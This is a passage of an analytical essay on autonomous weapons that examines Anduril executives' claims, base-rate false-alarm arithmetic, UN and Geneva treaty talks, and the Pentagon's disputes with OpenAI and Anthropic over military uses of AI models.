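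The military ethicist Heather Roff raised a different objection in Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning, avec Heather M. Roff*. She argued that a country that sends robots to rescue foreigners tells those people they aren't worth human lives. This objection applies to humanitarian interventions but is weaker against Luckey, who wants allies to defend themselves with American products.

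Luckey wants the United States to become "the world gun store", and he says he worries less about AI wiping everybody out than about evil people with mediocre technology. The website Mind Matters (2025) replied that selling autonomous weapons around the world would arm those people. Luckey answered in the Hoover Institution interview that countries can already buy from China or Russia. That may be a reason to compete for allies' orders, but it doesn't show that the weapons would stay with the people who bought them for defense.

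### Why consistent software can still be wrong

The Hoover interviewer read Luckey a warning from Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey disagreed, saying that engineers can build "formally verifiable" software that responds exactly the same way every time, even when it is based on AI, and that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He also said he would bet his life that the software would not mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer, because the destroyer's heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake are unmistakable.

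He is right that AI can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Once trained, a recognition program can be a fixed set of numbers and calculations. But a deterministic program can still be wrong, for example by labeling every trawler a destroyer.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Engineers could specify that a drone never releases a weapon outside certain coordinates, and prove that the code meets that specification, provided the drone's position reading is correct. Nobody can define "destroyer" in terms of pixels this way, so engineers train the software on examples. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but those networks took only five numbers as input, such as distance and speed. With images, researchers can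 sometimes prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the label the software gives it, but that label may still be wrong.

Brose sounded less confident than Luckey. Three weeks later, he told Douthat that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky" and need some retraining when they move to a new environment.

Luckey's answer covered only one of the two fighters Kissinger had asked about. Two programs can each follow their rules perfectly and still produce an absurd result together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set each price as a fixed multiple of the other seller's, and the price of a biology book about flies rose above $23 million. Anduril could verify every line of Fury's code and still not know what software the Chinese jet is running.

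The claim about destroyers is more plausible, but how far to trust an alert depends on how rare destroyers are and how often the software mistakes other vessels for them. In an invented example, a drone searches an area with 1,000 vessels, of which 10 are destroyers, and its software detects 99% of the destroyers. If it also mistakes 1% of the other 990 vessels for destroyers, it produces on average 9.9 correct alerts and 9.9 false ones, so half its alerts are wrong. If it mistakes only 0.01% of them, it produces on average about 0.1 false alerts, and about 1% of its alerts are wrong.

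Luckey is in effect claiming a false-alarm rate at least as good as the second. He may be right when the target is a large warship and the drone has several kinds of sensor. But even at the second rate, a drone that checked the 990 other vessels every hour would produce more than two false alerts a day, if the errors were independent.

He also chose two things that are easy to tell apart. China has a maritime militia that uses fishing boats, and its army has practiced landings with civilian ferries. During an invasion, the software might have to tell a boat that is fishing from one that is scouting for the navy, and the two could have the same outline, heat signature and wake.

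On land, the usual difficulty is telling fighters from civilians. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, and the software detects nine of the fighters but mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It would mark about 50 civilians along with the nine fighters. A better camera might not help much, because a farmer carrying a rifle can look like a fighter. Soldiers make such mistakes too, so a fair test would compare them with the software on the same scenes.

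Even a weapon that recognized targets perfectly could kill people whom soldiers would spare. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at CNAS, has written about a girl of five or six who scouted for the Taliban while his team hid on an Afghan mountain. By his reading of the law of war, she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. A machine that classified her correctly and applied the law as he reads it would have killed her. Scharre told Rodriguez, a podcast host, in October 2025 that human judgment, though flawed, keeps war from losing its humanity.

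### Do the leaders agree with one another?

Stephens has sounded the most cautious. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (February 2023), the journalist Kara Swisher asked whether a person, rather than AI, decides when an Altius strikes. "Yeah, absolutely," he said. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He wanted an accountable person involved in every decision that could kill, because people want somebody to blame for mistakes, and it is unclear who that is when a machine makes one.

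The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if nobody can fairly be blamed for what a weapon does, nobody should use it. Schimpf's answer, in the conversation with him and George, is that the commander who employs a weapon is accountable for its effects. That works well enough when the commander could have foreseen the mistake, but Human Rights Watch has objected that the law would seldom hold commanders liable for errors they couldn't predict. An army could partly solve this by making a named officer accept a weapon's error rate before using it, but somebody would first have to measure that rate.

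Stephens also appealed to just war theory, a tradition that goes back to Saint Augustine. It sets conditions for going to war, including a just cause and a legitimate authority, and separate conditions for fighting justly. Fighters must not target civilians, and incidental harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the military gain. Stephens's example was the 2022 strike in Kabul, in which a missile with no explosive killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri and, by Stephens's account, injured nobody else.

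The strike on Zawahiri is a good example of precision, but people chose him as the target, so it doesn't show that a machine should choose. People also chose the target of an American drone strike in Kabul 11 months earlier. That strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, so having a human in the loop clearly isn't enough to make a strike just.

Luckey departed from Stephens's position in the autumn of 2024, when he questioned the moral case against autonomous weapons in a talk at Pepperdine University. According to The Express Tribune's *Debate grows on AI weapons making life-or-death decisions* (2024), an Anduril spokesperson then said that Luckey hadn't meant that robots should decide on their own to kill, and that he was concerned about malicious people using harmful AI. The spokesperson also denied any conflict with Stephens.

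Luckey's later statements have undercut that clarification. In January 2025 Schimpf said that nobody was talking about "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies", and called the idea crazy. Less than three months later, Luckey told the TED audience that a ban on letting AI decide who lives and dies sounds good but isn't, and by December he was making the same point on Fox News.

Some of this disagreement is about vocabulary. All four men want a person to answer for the use of force, and Schimpf may have been picturing a machine with aims of its own, which Luckey doesn't want either. But a person can answer for an attack without having approved it, and the men differ on whether to allow that in a case such as the jammed drone that finds a tank on a road. By his 2023 standard, Stephens would have the drone hold its fire until a person approved. Luckey would let it attack if it made fewer mistakes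 than the alternative and somebody took responsibility. Brose would too, after rigorous testing and probably only in a declared war zone. So Luckey's position, at least, differs in substance from the one Stephens held in 2023.

Schimpf's position is less clear. He opposes glorifying violence, and he told Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*, that he hopes future wars will involve the "destruction of infrastructure, not killing". In the automated operation he described to George, the drones prompt a person to decide whether to engage. But he also called the automation of basic tasks the "crawl phase" and said he didn't want to design anything that would rule out more advanced forms later. He said how far to take automation is a matter of policy to work out with the military.

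## Who should set the limits: treaties, governments and AI companies

If how much to automate is a policy question, as Schimpf says, someone has to decide it. A treaty could bind many armies at once, but Luckey distrusts the campaign for one.

### Luckey's "shadow campaign"

In his October 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, Luckey said that America's adversaries were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into not using AI for weapons or defense.

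The voting record when Luckey spoke didn't fit this. Austria has led the push at the General Assembly, and Russia has opposed it from the start. The Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, and CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the result as 164 to 5. The United States voted yes, Russia voted no, and China, Iran and North Korea abstained.

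A month after his talk, Austria brought a second resolution with 27 co-sponsors. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Russia, Belarus and North Korea as the countries that voted against it in the full Assembly, while China and Iran abstained again. The third resolution passed by 164 to 6 in December 2025, with China abstaining for the third time. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia among the six, along with the United States, which had changed sides.

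None of these resolutions was binding, so Russia would have given up very little by voting yes. A government trying to talk the West out of military AI would presumably have done so.

Luckey does not appear to have offered any evidence of a covert campaign, though one might not show up in the votes. His strongest example is China. In 2018 China said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it later defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. To count, a weapon must, among other conditions, be impossible to stop once it has started. Such a ban could embarrass Western governments without restricting China's own programs. This is opportunistic, but China did it openly, in papers it submitted to the talks.

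Luckey also overstates what most supporters of a treaty want. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with systems that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The Red Cross would ban much the same things and restrict the rest. Under rules like these, Western armies could still use AI to shoot down drones and missiles. Even the drone that searches a road for tanks might stay legal, with limits on where and how long it could operate.

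### What happened in Geneva

The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 the members met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, followed the draft through the final night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no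 longer promised that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for the result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the same outcome more calmly. The members will keep talking until 2028 and have not committed to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would view it more pessimistically.

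In 2025 the American government also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, after supporting a version of it the year before. Explaining its broader change of course, the American delegation warned that the resolution could lead to centralized global control over a critical technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The fear is odd, since the text mainly called for more discussion, but the warning openly states what the administration doesn't want.

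Countries that keep their word would obey a treaty, but others might cheat. This is a better objection than Luckey's, and it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Cheating would be easy because the same drone can wait for a soldier's approval or attack without it, and the difference may be one software setting. Inspectors couldn't check this the way they count missile silos, because they can't see which setting an army will choose in a war.

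Supporters can answer that some bans work without inspectors. Members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and armies have largely avoided them. But armies never had much need for blinding lasers, whereas jamming gives them a strong reason to want drones that can attack on their own.

Land mines are a closer comparison, and their history shows that a ban can hold for decades and then lose the members who feel most threatened. In 1997 a large group of countries wrote a mine ban outside the Geneva convention, without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Poland followed in February 2026. All four border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all four had abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

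Løvold thinks countries that want rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, which probably means a treaty like the one on mines. The United States would almost certainly not join, so Anduril could keep selling to its main customer. But it might lose sales to allies that did join, which would matter to the company because its founder wants America to be the world's gun store.

### The partnership with OpenAI

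Without a treaty, national governments and sometimes the companies that make the AI set the limits. In December 2024, Anduril announced a partnership with one of those companies, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, to improve defenses against drones.

OpenAI and Anduril said in their joint announcement that OpenAI would supply its models and expertise, and that Anduril would supply its data on drone threats and operations to train the models. They said they would explore using the models to combine urgent information, reduce the burden on operators and improve their understanding of the situation. This would help an operator who has four seconds to decide about each drone, but it would also make the operator's approval depend on another layer of software.

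OpenAI said that the work was limited to defense against drones and did not involve systems designed to harm others. That restricts what the system may shoot at, but it doesn't require a human in the loop. The target is the most important thing to restrict, since a hostile drone usually has nobody aboard.

A year earlier, the partnership would have broken OpenAI's rules. Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when OpenAI deleted those words, The Intercept reported. The policy still banned using OpenAI's products to develop weapons. After the Anduril announcement, The Washington Post reported that some employees had objected on internal message boards. Some doubted that the technology would be used only for defense. One pointed out that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, also began as an air defense system.

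Two years after announcing their partnership, neither Anduril nor OpenAI appears to have publicly shown a fielded counter-drone product that uses an OpenAI model. One may exist in classified work, but on the public evidence the partnership has produced only an announcement and a plan.

### Anthropic refuses

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the same question on a larger scale. Anthropic already worked with the military. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

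Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on February 26. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anybody's life.

Amodei's reason for the other exception, fully autonomous weapons, was narrower than many people assumed. He said these weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's best AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His position is fairly close to Luckey's advice to ask, problem by problem, whether the technology does the job better, and the two disagree mainly about who should decide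 that.

The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Angelo (2026) notes in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that the government usually reserves this label for companies, such as Huawei, that are tied to foreign adversaries. Unlike simply ending a contract, the label restricts other contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in March, and the first rulings were mixed. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the label, along with President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

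### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Elon Musk's company xAI also made a deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's concerns and had written them into the contract.

The passages OpenAI published are weaker than that suggests. They let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, not approval of each attack, so this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI said the contract also fixes the rules as they stood at signing, which would at least stop a later defense secretary from loosening the limit by rewriting the directive.

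The more effective limit is technical. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud and would not install them on weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data center, so the models can't be used in the situation where autonomy is most useful. A model in the cloud could still help pick targets before a drone takes off.

In early March, after a public backlash, OpenAI added language against intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic.

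### Is it undemocratic to refuse?

Luckey took the government's side. In a New York Post interview quoted by Angelo, he said that these decisions should be "in the hands of the people". He argued that anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with is asking for a "corporatocracy". He said he sells to whomever the US government tells him he can, and that doing otherwise would leave executives in control of foreign policy. Stephens had argued more mildly in 2024 that there was little use in Anduril adding its own limits to the government's.

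This argument has an important gap. A government that bars Anduril from selling to Russia limits what Anduril can do, but that doesn't oblige Anduril to sell to every buyer the government approves, much less to sell every product for every purpose. A company can decline work without overriding the democratic process, as a printer does when he turns down a campaign's leaflets.

Luckey's own example counts against him, because Google's withdrawal didn't stop the government from doing what it wanted. In 2018 Google gave up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey says this approach would have given Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president. But Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became one of its main contractors. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 didn't stop the government either,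 because the Pentagon had two replacements almost immediately.

By Luckey's standard, Anduril was also at fault in 2018, when it said it would not build lethal weapons. And in 2024 it was willing to build a military product with a supplier that limited the work to counter-drone defense.

Luckey's argument is stronger when a supplier keeps control over how its product is used after selling it. In a post on X during the dispute, he asked readers to imagine a missile company that forbids the targeting of innocent civilians and can shut off its missiles if it thinks the government has broken the rule. Even a rule that sounds unobjectionable requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and here the missile company would decide, possibly in the middle of a war.

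One businessman has already overruled an elected government at war on an operation it thought important. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and Ukraine had no comparable service to turn to.

The power of a refusal therefore depends on whether the customer has an alternative. Anthropic's position was stronger than Google's had been, because for a time it was the only leading AI company whose models the Pentagon could use on classified networks. If every leading company imposed the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have no alternative, and Luckey's complaint would be much more serious. The sensible remedies are to settle the terms before buying and to keep a second supplier. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions in an earlier contract but later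 wanted them removed.

The Defense Production Act also gives the government a legal way to insist, by letting it require companies to give priority to defense orders. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The act's reach is disputed, particularly when the government wants a company to change its product. But Congress passed it and courts can review its use, so using it against a supplier that refuses is more democratic than applying a label meant for security threats. Luckey's argument supports the Pentagon's right to take its business elsewhere, but does much less to justify punishing Anthropic for refusing.

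Congress has never voted on whether a machine may attack without a person's approval. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive, which the defense secretary can revise without a vote. Amodei's point about surveillance is similar, since the purchases he describes are legal largely because Congress wrote the privacy laws before anyone could analyze the data this way. A company that does whatever the law allows is therefore deferring more to officials, or to outdated laws, than to voters. Nobody elected Amodei either, so the gap in the law is mostly a reason for Congress to fill it. Until Congress does, it seems reasonable for a supplier to say openly what it won't sell, provided the government remains free to buy from another company.

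### Advising the government they defer to

Deferring to the government is easier for Anduril because people from the company help to shape government decisions. Stephens worked on Trump's 2016 transition shortly before he helped found Anduril, and in late 2024 newspapers named him as a candidate for deputy defense secretary, though Trump chose somebody else. Michael Obadal, a senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025. During his confirmation, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him to give up his Anduril stock.

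Anduril has also campaigned to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, including in a 2022 manifesto called *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products where it can, which suits Anduril because it develops products before looking for a buyer. Many people outside the company had wanted the same reform for years, so Anduril isn't solely responsible for it.

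None of this is improper in itself. Companies may lobby, and officials need to understand drones to buy good ones. But it complicates Luckey's account, in which the company simply carries out the public's decisions.

Project Meridian further complicates the question of who should set the limits, because Luckey is one of the study's three leaders. In *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, Terrill (2026) quotes Hegseth's assurance that the project is "not about developing new strategies or new policies". Its purpose is to identify the domains the military must conquer and the "capabilities we must master". Stanciuc quotes a description of its range, from underground to the space between the Earth and the moon.

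Hegseth's assurance helps a little, because if the study stays away from policy, Luckey won't be rewriting the directive on autonomous weapons. But a list of capabilities the military must master is close to a list of things for it to buy, and Luckey owns part of a company that sells to the military. Days before the announcement, he told the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that the military needs unified command and control, in which every sensor can serve every weapon. He may well be right, but Anduril's Lattice software is designed to do that.

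Jairaj (2026), in *Pete Hegseth just handed the keys to the Pentagon's future*, called the appointments a "massive conflict of interest". The Pentagon dismissed the concern, but its reply doesn't address the problem. Luckey could give sincere advice and still recommend what Anduril sells, because he founded the company to build what he thought the military needed.

Musk's refusal over Crimea best illustrates Luckey's fear of corporate power, so his role in helping Luckey advise the Pentagon on what it needs is also awkward for Luckey's argument. Anthropic stated its refusal in public, and the Pentagon could reject its terms and buy from a competitor. Voters will find it much harder to judge the influence of advisers inside the Pentagon, particularly if the Pentagon keeps their recommendations secret.
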